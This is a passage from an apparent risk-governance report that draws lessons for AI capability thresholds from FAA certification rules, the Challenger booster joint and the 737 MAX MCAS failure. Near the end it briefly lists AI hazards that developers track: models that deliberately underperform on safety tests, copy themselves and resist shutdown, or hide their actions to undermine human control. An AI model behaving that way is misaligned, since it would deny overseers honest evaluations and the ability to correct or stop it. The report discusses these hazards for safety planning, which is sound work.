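Staff plot each possible effect of a hazard separately, and the point in the highest risk region sets the level for the whole hazard. The FAA used accident data to decide where the regions begin and end. For each level, the FAA sets out what must happen and who can accept the risk:

| Risk level | What must happen | Who can accept the risk |
|---|---|---|
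| High | Mitigation, tracking and monitoring | Heads of the FAA's main branches |
| Medium | Tracking and monitoring | Managers with authority over the issue |
| Low | Documentation | Set by each branch |

The FAA wants managers to accept risks at the lowest level with the authority to do so. Severity alone does not send a hazard to the highest level. If managers let an existing operation continue, they have accepted its risk even if nobody has signed for it, just as ignored risks count as accepted under the NIST guidance. A planned change, however, cannot go ahead without a signature.

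The order departs furthest from severity-first escalation at very low probabilities. It does not require staff to consider an effect with a probability below one in 100 billion, however many people it would kill. At 10 million flight hours a year, an effect that rare would occur less than once in 10,000 years.

A second provision limits the use of this cut-off. Analysts cannot put an effect in the lowest likelihood band if they rely largely on expert judgement, so judgement alone can never take a hazard below the cut-off. The FAA prefers calculation to measurement, and measurement to judgement, because human bias makes judgement the least precise. An AI company could copy this provision directly, so that an executive's opinion that a catastrophe is almost impossible would not be enough to remove that risk from the register.

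### Single points of failure in the FAA's matrix

The FAA's 2017 order had a provision closer to severity-first escalation. A catastrophic but extremely improbable hazard normally counted as medium risk. It counted as high risk if it could result from a single-point failure (the failure of a part with no backup) or a common-cause failure (one fault that disables several parts at once). Only the most senior managers could then accept the risk, however unlikely staff thought the hazard was.

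The current order leaves more to judgement. The FAA notes that some of its offices look for these failures and may adjust risk levels "when appropriate".

Common-cause failures deserve special treatment because they can make a low estimate far too low. Suppose two safety devices each fail once in 10,000 uses. If they fail independently, both will fail once in 100 million uses. But if a shared power fault disables both once in 100,000 uses, the true rate is at least 1,000 times higher. An AI company could similarly underestimate its risk if it multiplies the failure rates of two safeguards that a single attack can defeat.

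### Design certification: severity sets the permitted probability

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show the FAA that the design is safe. The main rule for aircraft systems is section 25.1309 of title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. The current text comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024.

The manufacturer works out how the aircraft's systems could fail and what each failure, or combination of failures, would do to the aircraft. The more severe the effect, the rarer the failure or combination has to be.

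| Failure condition | Effect | Required likelihood | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | Not expected in the life of each aircraft, but may happen several times across a number of them |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | May happen a few times across all aircraft of the type |
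| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | Not expected in the total life of all aircraft of the type |

Engineers usually take "extremely improbable" to mean one in a billion per flight hour or less. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the number comes from. The overall goal is less than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. If an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each can have a hundredth of that total:

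1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The calculation works only if there are about 100 such conditions. With 1,000, each exactly at its limit, accidents would be ten times as frequent as the goal allows. An AI company that set a maximum probability for each row of its risk register would have the same problem, because the total also depends on how many risks there are, including any the register omits.

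So far the rule is a risk threshold, and likelihood is central to it. Under the rule, a catastrophic failure condition also "must not result from a single failure", however improbable that failure is. This requirement is stricter than severity-first escalation, which still lets a senior person formally accept the risk.

The single-failure rule excludes some hazards, such as failures of the aircraft's basic structure and engine rotors that break apart and throw pieces through the casing. Other regulations cover those hazards.

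### A worked example: the thrust reverser

A thrust reverser directs an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. If one deploys in flight, the pilots may lose control. Under the regulations, the manufacturer can either show that the aircraft would still fly and land safely, or assume that the aircraft would be lost and show that the reverser system meets section 25.1309. According to the FAA, Boeing combined the two approaches for the MD-11 airliner, showing that pilots could control the aircraft in some flight conditions and that the reverser was reliable enough for the rest.

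Suppose a manufacturer chooses the second option, and its first design has one lock that breaks once in 10 billion flight hours. That rate is a tenth of the one-in-a-billion limit, but the FAA would have to reject the design because a single failure could destroy the aircraft.

The manufacturer adds another lock, so that the reverser can deploy only if both are broken. Each breaks once in a million flight hours. A cockpit warning shows at once when lock B breaks, and mechanics repair it before the next flight. Lock A can break without anyone noticing, so mechanics inspect it every 500 flight hours. Just before an inspection, the chance that lock A is already broken is about

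500 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/2,000

The chance that lock B then breaks in the next hour, releasing the reverser, is

1/2,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/2,000,000,000

The average chance over the time between inspections is about half that, or one in 4 billion per flight hour. The design now passes both tests for a catastrophic failure condition, as long as no single fault can release both locks.

The 2024 revision added more tests because of failures like the one in lock A. Engineers call these latent failures, and the earlier regulations could allow an aircraft in which one of them, combined with a second failure, would cause a catastrophe. Where two failures can destroy the aircraft and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must now show three things:

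- Adding further protection, such as a third lock, would be impractical.
- Once the hidden failure has happened, the remaining chance of catastrophe is still remote, which engineers conventionally put at no more than one in 100,000 per flight hour. Here it is one in a million.
- The chance that the hidden failure is present is no more than one in 1,000. Here it is at most one in 2,000.

The last test can reject a design with a very low overall probability. Suppose lock B is 100 times more reliable, and mechanics inspect lock A only every 5,000 hours. Just before an inspection, the chance of deployment is about one in 20 billion per flight hour, well within the limit. But by then one aircraft in 200 would have a broken lock A and only one lock left to prevent a crash, so the design fails the test.

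The FAA had proposed a one-in-1,000 limit for all significant hidden failures, including those that are dangerous only in combination with several other failures. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this could be burdensome, and other countries' regulators asked for the European wording, which has no such limit. The FAA moved the broader limit into its guidance as one way to comply.

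AI safeguards can have hidden failures too. A filter meant to block dangerous answers might stop working after a software update, and nobody would know until someone tested it or a user got a dangerous answer. Applying the aviation rule would mean testing each safeguard often enough that it is unlikely to be broken at any given time, even when the other safeguards look strong.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

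The FAA exempts flight control jams from the probability limits in section 25.1309 because working out numerical probabilities for them "is not practical". The manufacturer must instead assume that a control has jammed, in any position it normally reaches and at almost any point in normal flight, and show that the aircraft can still fly and land safely. Any further failures that would prevent this must have a combined probability of no more than one in 1,000.

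This part of aviation's rules is the best fit for a catastrophe of unknown likelihood. The FAA asks whether the aircraft would survive jammed controls, and it neither asks anyone to guess how often controls jam nor passes the problem to a senior manager.

An AI company could do the same with misuse by assuming that an attacker has already bypassed the model's safety training, then testing whether account checks, output filters and monitoring would prevent serious harm. The result would be less certain than in aviation, because engineers can analyse or test how an aircraft flies with a jammed rudder, but an AI company's testers may not think of everything an attacker would try next.

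### Scoring near misses by the barriers that were left

Airlines also have to decide which of their many incident reports to investigate first. The ARMS Working Group, a group of aviation safety specialists, developed a method for this between 2007 and 2010 and described it in *The ARMS Methodology for Operational Risk Assessment in Aviation Organisations*. Its first step, event risk classification, scores each event by urgency.

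ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) explains how the scoring works. The analyst first asks what the most credible outcome would have been if the event had turned into an accident, then how effective the remaining barriers were between the event and that accident. The answers give one of 13 scores, from 1 for a benign event to 2,500 for the most serious.

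In a presentation of the method, Nisula (2010) lists the barriers against a fire in an aircraft lavatory: a smoking ban, a smoke detector, a fire-resistant container, a fire extinguisher and cabin materials that do not give off poisonous fumes. Suppose a passenger's cigarette sets fire to paper in the bin and the detector fails, but a crew member happens to smell smoke and puts the fire out. The most credible accident would have been a serious fire in flight. The ban and the detector had already failed, so the score depends on how well the container, the extinguisher and the cabin materials would have worked.

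The analyst doesn't need to know how often passengers smoke in lavatories, because this fire has already happened. The analyst still has to judge probability to some extent, since assessing the remaining barriers means judging how easily the fire could have spread. That question is narrower, and ICAO considers the answers much less subjective than ordinary likelihood scores.

Airlines can also add up the scores to see whether risk is rising. One event at the top of the scale counts as much as 2,500 benign ones, so a long list of trivial reports will not hide a near disaster.

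An AI company could score its near misses this way. If a user got past a model's safety training and only the last filter blocked instructions for a weapon, the event would score highly even if it had happened only once. The company would first need an agreed list of its barriers. ICAO notes that the method was not designed for use outside aviation. The method also assumes that accidents follow a simple chain of events, and its developers no longer maintain it.

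A more serious weakness for tail risks is that analysts score the most credible accident rather than the worst one. An AI incident that would probably have caused a minor loss, but might have killed thousands, could therefore get a low score. Event classification also applies only after something has gone wrong, so it cannot replace a forward-looking risk register.

### The conditions that AI lacks

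As the Frontier Model Forum pointed out, aviation's probability limits work because regulators have data and understand how aircraft fail. An airliner's systems consist of parts with defined functions, and engineers can trace what happens when each part stops working. A large AI model has no comparable list of parts. Its abilities come from training, and users keep finding uses that its developers did not plan for. It is therefore hard to tell whether a register of AI hazards is nearly complete, and if many hazards are missing, limiting the probability of each listed one does not control the total risk.

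Counting crashes cannot confirm that the probability of a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour. US airlines flew about 18 million hours a year between 2009 and 2018, according to the FAA, and at that rate a billion flight hours would take about 55 years. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts, which they can measure. AI companies can measure common failures, such as wrong answers, but have no similar way to calculate the probability of a catastrophe.

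Near misses could fill part of this gap. The FAA lets its staff use events such as runway incursions to estimate the likelihood of accidents that have rarely or never happened. Staff also have to choose a suitable measure of exposure. The FAA suggests hours for an engine system that runs throughout a flight, and the number of flights for landing gear that collapses on touchdown. AI has no agreed measure of exposure. The number of conversations might suit bad medical advice, but probably not model theft, since one stolen copy could be enough for a catastrophe.

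Aviation's methods are also difficult to apply to deliberate harm. The FAA's severity definitions cover only unintentional effects, and its calculations treat failures as chance events. Someone trying to misuse an AI model will look for cases where its safeguards fail together, and can share a method that works with others. Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards can therefore make misuse look much rarer than it is.

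The harm from a plane crash also has a practical upper limit, set largely by the number of people on board and on the ground nearby. The FAA can therefore use a single catastrophic category with one maximum probability. AI catastrophes could vary far more in size, so one maximum probability would not suit them all.

Finally, an airliner manufacturer has to convince an outside regulator, using definitions that the manufacturer did not write. This does not always work, as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed, but it makes a self-serving estimate less likely to be accepted. AI developers still largely set their own thresholds and judge their own results, although governments have begun to change this. As long as developers do so, the single-failure rule and the jam rule are safer for an AI company to copy than the one-in-a-billion limit, because neither starts from the company's own estimate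 of how likely the catastrophe is.

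## What severity-first rules did in the Space Shuttle and Boeing 737 MAX programmes

NASA came closer to severity-first escalation than civil aviation did. Its engineers classed Space Shuttle parts by the worst effect their failure could have, and NASA could not fly a part whose failure might kill the crew until a senior official had approved it. The booster joint whose failure destroyed the Shuttle Challenger in 1986 was in this class, and an official at headquarters had approved it three years earlier.

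In the Boeing 737 MAX programme, the process went wrong earlier, when Boeing rated the malfunction behind both fatal crashes as less than catastrophic. Aviation's strictest rules therefore did not apply to it. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that more crashes would follow, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying.

### The Critical Items List

NASA's engineers used failure mode and effects analysis without scoring occurrence or detection. They assumed the worst conditions and put each part in one of five classes, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, defined as follows.

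| Criticality class | Worst effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of life or of the Shuttle if the part fails |
| 1R | Loss of life or of the Shuttle if the part and its backup both fail |
| 2 | Loss of the mission if the part fails |
| 2R | Loss of the mission if the part and its backup both fail |
| 3 | Anything less |

The programme's rules required most systems to be "fail-safe", meaning the crew could still end the mission successfully after one failure. A class 1 part broke this requirement, so NASA needed a waiver, or written permission to break the rule, before using it. Engineers wrote a "retention rationale", an argument for keeping the design as it was, and the waiver request went from the project office to the programme office and then to headquarters. The parts and their rationales made up the Critical Items List.

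The waiver served the same purpose as the signed acceptance in severity-first escalation, and likelihood had no effect on a part's class. NASA's version was stricter in that engineers assumed the worst possible conditions without asking whether they were credible.

### The booster joint

Each of the Shuttle's two solid rocket boosters was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside, with the second ring as a backup for the first. In 1977, a pressure test showed that the joint opened under load, although the designers had expected it to close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected to the design, and a January 1978 memo warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, did not believe the test indicated a serious problem.

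In November 1980, NASA put the joint in class 1R, treating the second ring as a working backup. But according to the same entry, nobody could verify the backup once pressure in the motor passed about 40 per cent of its expected maximum. Arnold Aldrich, who later managed the Shuttle programme, told the Presidential Commission that he would have put a joint with that description in class 1. After further tests in 1982, Marshall's managers concluded that they could not rely on the second ring, and that December they moved the joint to class 1.

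The joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other NASA managers said the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this. He recalled that people in the programme had thought the booster "probably one of the least worrisome things we had".

Up to this point, the severity rule had worked. Engineers had identified a joint that could kill the crew, and the decision had reached headquarters. But the rationale that came with it was one-sided, according to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), an audit that NASA requested after the accident. The rationale cited successful test firings and 1,076 joints tested on an older rocket, the Titan III. It left out the differences between the two designs, a failure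 in a pressure test, and hot-gas damage to a ring on the second Shuttle flight. Nobody updated the rationale when there was more damage on later flights.

Many managers also kept believing that the joint had a working backup. Glynn Lunney, who ran the Shuttle programme in 1983, approved the waiver on the assumption that both rings would work except in extreme cases. Most of the paperwork on joint problems still listed the joint as 1R, so a manager who read it would have thought there was a backup. One tracking system still listed it that way five weeks after the accident.

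### How waivers became routine

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, NASA and Thiokol calculated how much erosion they could accept. They put the worst case at 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, which left a margin of about 5 per cent. On a flight in April 1985, a ring in one of the nozzle joints lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The gas also damaged the second ring, but it held.

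Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by imposing a "launch constraint". Under Marshall's procedures, this should have held up flights until engineers had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur. Mulloy waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's last. Marshall was supposed to report the constraint to the programme office, but neither that office nor headquarters heard about it. On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's last launch, staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed.

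In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman described how officials treated each safe flight as a reason to accept the same risk again. Because gas had eroded a ring only a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail, they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that engineers had not designed the rings to erode, so any erosion was a sign that they did not understand the joint. A bridge likewise has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load.

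Feynman found the same drift in the Shuttle's main engines. The original rule seems to have been that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice as long as the period NASA wanted to certify. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds, which removed the twofold margin.

The National Research Council found that routine exceptions went well beyond the boosters. NASA waived an average of two launch criteria per launch. The council saw no formal standard for approving waivers of critical items. In the meetings it observed, a request appeared to go through as long as nobody asked for further work. The council recommended a list of launch criteria that nobody could waive.

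Routine waivers count against severity-first escalation, because a senior person can satisfy the rule by signing a waiver, and signing becomes no harder with repetition. The single-failure rule for airliners avoids this by not allowing anyone to sign off an exception. Capability thresholds could fail in the same way if a company moves the threshold whenever a model is about to cross it, as NASA did with its standard for the turbine blades.

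### What the class could not show

Challenger launched on 28 January 1986 with its booster joints at about 31°F. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. The night before, managers and engineers had discussed whether cold made the O-rings that sealed the joints less reliable. They compared the temperatures of flights on which O-rings had been damaged and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F.

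They had left out the flights without damage. When the Presidential Commission included every flight, it found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above. The joint had been in class 1 whatever the temperature, so its class did not show that this launch was more dangerous than the others. Even a rough estimate of likelihood from data NASA already had would have shown this.

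### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA did have estimates of the probability of losing a Shuttle, but they differed by a factor of a thousand. Feynman collected these figures.

| Failure | Who made the estimate | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the Shuttle and crew | Working engineers | About 1 in 100 |
| Loss of the Shuttle and crew | NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Main engine failure | Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
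| Main engine failure | Marshall engineers | 1 in 300 |
| Main engine failure | Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Main engine failure | NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

If the chance of losing a Shuttle had been one in 100,000 per flight, NASA could have launched one every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. Earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed far more often. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that a rate slightly below one in 100 was possible with special care. These rates are per rocket, and the Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, so its risk from them was double.

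NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew. They argued that the probability of success with people on board was "necessarily very close to 1.0" and that engineering judgement was a better guide than statistics. Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials' appeal to judgement also did not explain why NASA's own engineers judged the risk to be so much higher.

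The Shuttle's 24 safe flights before the accident could not settle the disagreement. They were almost certain if management was right, but if the engineers were right, there was still a 79 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The chance of at least one loss in the first 25 flights was

1 − (1 − 1/100)²⁵ ≈ 22 per cent

on the engineers' figure, and about one in 4,000 on management's. By the time the Shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

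This disagreement is an argument against probability-weighted ranking when the people who want to launch also supply the probability. With seven people on board, the engineers' figure gives 0.07 expected deaths per flight, and management's gives 0.00007. A register that used management's figure would have ranked the loss of a Shuttle below many ordinary workplace risks. NASA's severity classes avoided this particular error because no estimate of likelihood could move the joint out of class 1.

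### A list too long to use

Before the accident, the Critical Items List had 2,369 items in classes 1 and 1R. NASA then reanalysed the whole Shuttle under stricter rules, which covered individual components and added pressure vessels. By November 1987 the total had reached 4,686. In the main engines' turbomachinery alone, the number rose from 8 to 67. At one hour per item, a manager would need more than two working years to review the full list.

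NASA's instructions treated all of these items equally. Managers defended this by arguing that each item could, by definition, destroy the Shuttle. The National Research Council replied that equal treatment could make flights less safe, because it drew senior managers' attention away from the failures most likely to kill someone. Before the Challenger accident, the orbiter, which carried the crew, had 56 class 1 failures in flight, and none led to the worst outcome that engineers had assumed.

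The council compared the Shuttle with a nuclear power plant. Analysts of a modern plant typically find several million sequences of events that could melt the reactor core, but five to ten of them account for 90 per cent of the risk, and those are studied exhaustively.

It recommended that NASA consider two probabilities before granting a waiver: the chance that the part fails, and the chance that the failure then has its worst effect. Suppose a valve fails once in 100 flights, but only one such failure in 1,000 destroys the Shuttle. A seal fails once in 1,000 flights, and half of its failures destroy the Shuttle. Both parts are in class 1, but their risks per flight are very different:

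valve: 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

seal: 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000

The seal is 50 times as dangerous as the valve, even though it fails a tenth as often. Under the council's proposal, top managers would study parts like the seal, and lower levels would handle parts like the valve.

The list's length is a drawback of severity-first escalation when a company also uses the list to divide up senior people's time. It is less clear that probability-weighted ranking would have saved Challenger. In 1983, managers considered the booster one of their smaller worries, so they would probably have given the joint a low probability and ranked it near the bottom. Damage to the joints between booster segments later became more common, rising from one of the first nine flights to more than half of the next 16. Ranking would have helped if someone had updated the joint's probability as the damage reports came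 in, but nobody had updated its retention rationale.

NASA began to rank its critical items in 1987. Each project manager was to send the programme's deputy director a list of the 20 riskiest items. The council welcomed the ranking but worried that the measures of risk it used were ambiguous and that the results might not affect preparations for the next flight.

The council also urged NASA to adopt probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers trace the combinations of failures that could cause a disaster and estimate the probability of each. It did not want numbers to replace sound technical judgement. NASA adopted the method and in 2011 published the second edition of a guide to it for managers and engineers. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) cites that guide as an example of practice the FAA could learn from.

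### How MCAS escaped the strictest analysis

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing all 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) played a key role in both crashes. MCAS pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and on the Lion Air flight the sensor's reading was wrong.

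The rule against single points of failure in airliner systems applies only where the result is rated catastrophic. Boeing gave an unwanted activation of MCAS a lower rating because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The rule therefore allowed a design in which one faulty sensor could set off MCAS.

Boeing had evidence against its assumption. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to react to this kind of problem within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted the event in at least six internal documents, but could find no record of telling the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee he had learned of the test only in 2020. He also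 said he had always known such a failure would be catastrophic if the pilots did not step in.

Teal's answer shows that Boeing had in effect used an estimate of likelihood to lower the severity rating. A pilot's quick reaction makes a crash less likely but doesn't make it less deadly. An AI company would make the same mistake if it rated help with a biological weapon as a moderate harm because its filters would probably block the answer.

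The rating also went out of date, because Boeing redesigned MCAS during flight tests without repeating its analysis of single and multiple failures. Its hazard table still listed MCAS's earlier limits. Engineers had identified false data from a single sensor as a possible fault but left it out of the failure analysis. They judged repeated activations to be no worse than one. They also considered the loss of one sensor followed by false data from the other, but accepted it without a simulator test because they thought it extremely improbable.

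After the first crash, Boeing reviewed this work and found no breach of FAA regulations, and a draft FAA review agreed. The House Transportation Committee concluded from this that the certification process itself needed repair. It also blamed commercial pressure on Boeing, which wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably. The committee's majority staff wrote the report, often in harsh language, but the test result and the gaps in the analysis come from Boeing's own records.

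A severity rating that is too low weakens any rule that uses severity, but it does the most harm under severity-first escalation, because an entry below the severity cutoff never reaches a senior person who might question the rating. Under probability-weighted ranking, the entry would stay on the list and might move up if the fault turned out to be common.

### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

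Eight days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond to the malfunction. Its staff then estimated the remaining risk with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which the agency uses to decide whether aircraft in service are unsafe and what action to take. They assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly.

The result, dated 3 December 2018, was that without a change to MCAS the fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its life, killing more than 2,900 people, even with the directive in force. The House Transportation Committee puts the fleet at 4,800 aircraft and its life at 30 years, or one crash every two years. Good Morning America reported the same number of crashes but a life of about 45 years, or one crash every three years.

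Even spread over decades, 15 crashes would far exceed the FAA's usual limit for catastrophic failures, which is one per billion flight hours. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet would fly 432 million hours, and 15 crashes would come to about one per 29 million hours, roughly 35 times the limit.

The risk looked much smaller over the few months before a repair. The FAA expected Boeing to have new software by July 2019. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. About 350 aircraft flying for seven months would add up to some 200 such years, so the chance of another crash before the repair was

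200 ÷ 9,600 ≈ 2 per cent

That figure depended on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. The committee considered this far too optimistic, given how Boeing's own test pilot had performed. If one pilot in ten failed, the figure would be about 20 per cent. A manager who looked only at the original figure might have thought it reasonable to wait.

FAA staff presented the estimate to a review board in Seattle on 11 December. The agency had already decided that MCAS needed a permanent design change, and it let the aircraft fly in the meantime. Between the two crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, which brought the fleet to 387. The Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019. The next day, while regulators elsewhere were grounding the aircraft, the FAA declared it still fit to fly. The FAA grounded the fleet on 13 March.

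FAA officials defended the decision to wait. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the agency after the crashes, testified that the FAA had not known the root cause of the first crash when it made the estimate. He later acknowledged in written answers that the FAA had known after that crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. Ali Bahrami, the agency's most senior safety official, said that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things.

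Bahrami also said that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate, and the FAA would not tell the committee which of its leaders had known about it. Staff had produced the estimate within five weeks of the crash, and it was good enough to show that the aircraft needed a repair. But nothing guaranteed that a senior person would see it and have to decide whether passengers should keep flying. This counts against using probability-weighted ranking alone, because a ranking can show that a risk is large without obliging anyone to stop the activity.

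Congress ordered an outside review of TARAM in 2020, after questions about the MAX estimate, according to Inquirer News' *Independent review urges updates to FAA risk reports*. The National Academies' review called the method an important part of safety decisions and made 13 recommendations for improving it. It found that the method had no apparent way to assess how reliably pilots and other crew act in a given situation, which was the weakest point of the MAX estimate. Most inputs had no measure of uncertainty. Analysts who tested their assumptions changed only one at a time, so they could miss the effect of several being wrong together. The FAA had only one recognised expert in the method.

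The reviewers wanted the FAA to study whether independent experts could check major estimates and the decisions based on them. They also considered it critical that the head of the FAA and senior staff see and understand the results for any potentially unsafe condition with significant consequences. An AI company that estimates the probability of a catastrophe would need a similar requirement. Before it sees the estimate, it would also have to decide what result would stop a release.

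## How capability thresholds trigger safeguards

Before testing a model, an AI company can decide which results would stop its release. Many developers do this with capability thresholds, which require specified safeguards once tests find a dangerous ability or can no longer rule it out. Developers choose which abilities get a threshold largely by how severe the harm could be. The likelihood of harm matters mostly at the end, when they judge whether their safeguards are good enough, and they rarely express it as a number.

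OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish their rules and keep revising them. OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025 and announced further changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, in April 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026.

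### Choosing the dangers

OpenAI sets thresholds for an ability only if five conditions are met. The harm it could cause must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. There must be a plausible path from the ability to the harm. OpenAI must have, or be able to build, tests that closely track the danger. The harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it in the same way with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI finds that three areas meet all five conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI.

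Of OpenAI's criteria for setting a capability threshold, only severity is defined by a number. "Plausible" means that OpenAI can identify a causal path to the harm, however unlikely, so a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance per year could qualify. Severity-first escalation would select dangers in much the same way, except that it does not require them to be measurable. OpenAI sets no threshold for a hazard it cannot measure, however bad the outcome could be.

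Such hazards go on a separate research list. The list includes models that deliberately do badly on safety tests and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown. It also includes help with nuclear weapons, which OpenAI cannot fully study without classified information.

Google considers likelihood at this stage, but only as a judgement. It chose the areas where it thinks severe risks "may be most likely to arise": weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. Anthropic focuses on the worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

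These choices leave different risks uncovered. OpenAI and Google have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's table has none. Google has an exploratory threshold for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, arguing that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions and do not fit its definition of severe harm. A model that is exceptionally good at manipulating voters could therefore trigger safeguards at Google but not under OpenAI's framework.

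### Turning a danger into an ability

Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from having the idea and acquiring materials to releasing the finished agent. A novice who gets a model's help with one stage may still get stuck at the next, so the threshold has to cover the whole task.

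All three companies have a threshold for helping people without specialist training to make dangerous weapons.

| Company | Wording of the threshold | What would count as crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | Someone with basic technical training could make a known agent with the model's help, but not with the tools of 2021 |
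| Google ("CBRN uplift level 1") | Gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", with "additional expected harm at severe scale" | In Google's scenarios, such a group does so much better than it would without generative AI that severe harm becomes a greater danger |
| Anthropic (known weapons) | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | People with, say, an undergraduate science degree get much further towards making a weapon and using it |

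None of these thresholds contains a number, so someone has to judge what "meaningful" or "significantly" means. Magic, a company that builds AI coding models, has a more exact threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it cuts an expert's cost of breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold.

Google's wording is also ambiguous, because "severe scale" could describe either the attack or the expected harm. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by one in 100,000. The attack would be severe, but the model adds only one expected death a year. It crosses the threshold under the first reading but probably not under the second.

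Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Google compares it with a world that has no generative AI. Neither baseline changes when competitors release better models, so neither company can stay below its threshold by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same help. Amazon counts only the help a model gives beyond what other public tools and research provide, so as those tools improve, a model has to be more dangerous to cross Amazon's threshold.

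Companies often set more than one threshold for the same danger. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical", after dropping "low" and "medium" because they played no practical role. A High capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a Critical one creates an unprecedented danger. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

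In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but less than the severe harm covered by its "critical capability levels". One tracked level is for help with weapons of mass destruction. Another is for models that understand their own situation and can hide their actions well enough that Google "cannot rule out" their undermining human control. Google applies lighter requirements at tracked levels and does not demand the full written safety argument that it requires at a critical level.

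### Testing with a margin

A developer's testers may get less out of a model than a determined attacker would. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses requests for safety reasons, with the most powerful settings and the best available software for using tools and working through long tasks. If OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, its testers should also retrain the model as an attacker could. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models.

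OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides beforehand what score would mean a model may have reached a threshold. It can then run slower studies, such as having experts try to misuse the model or doing biology lab experiments.

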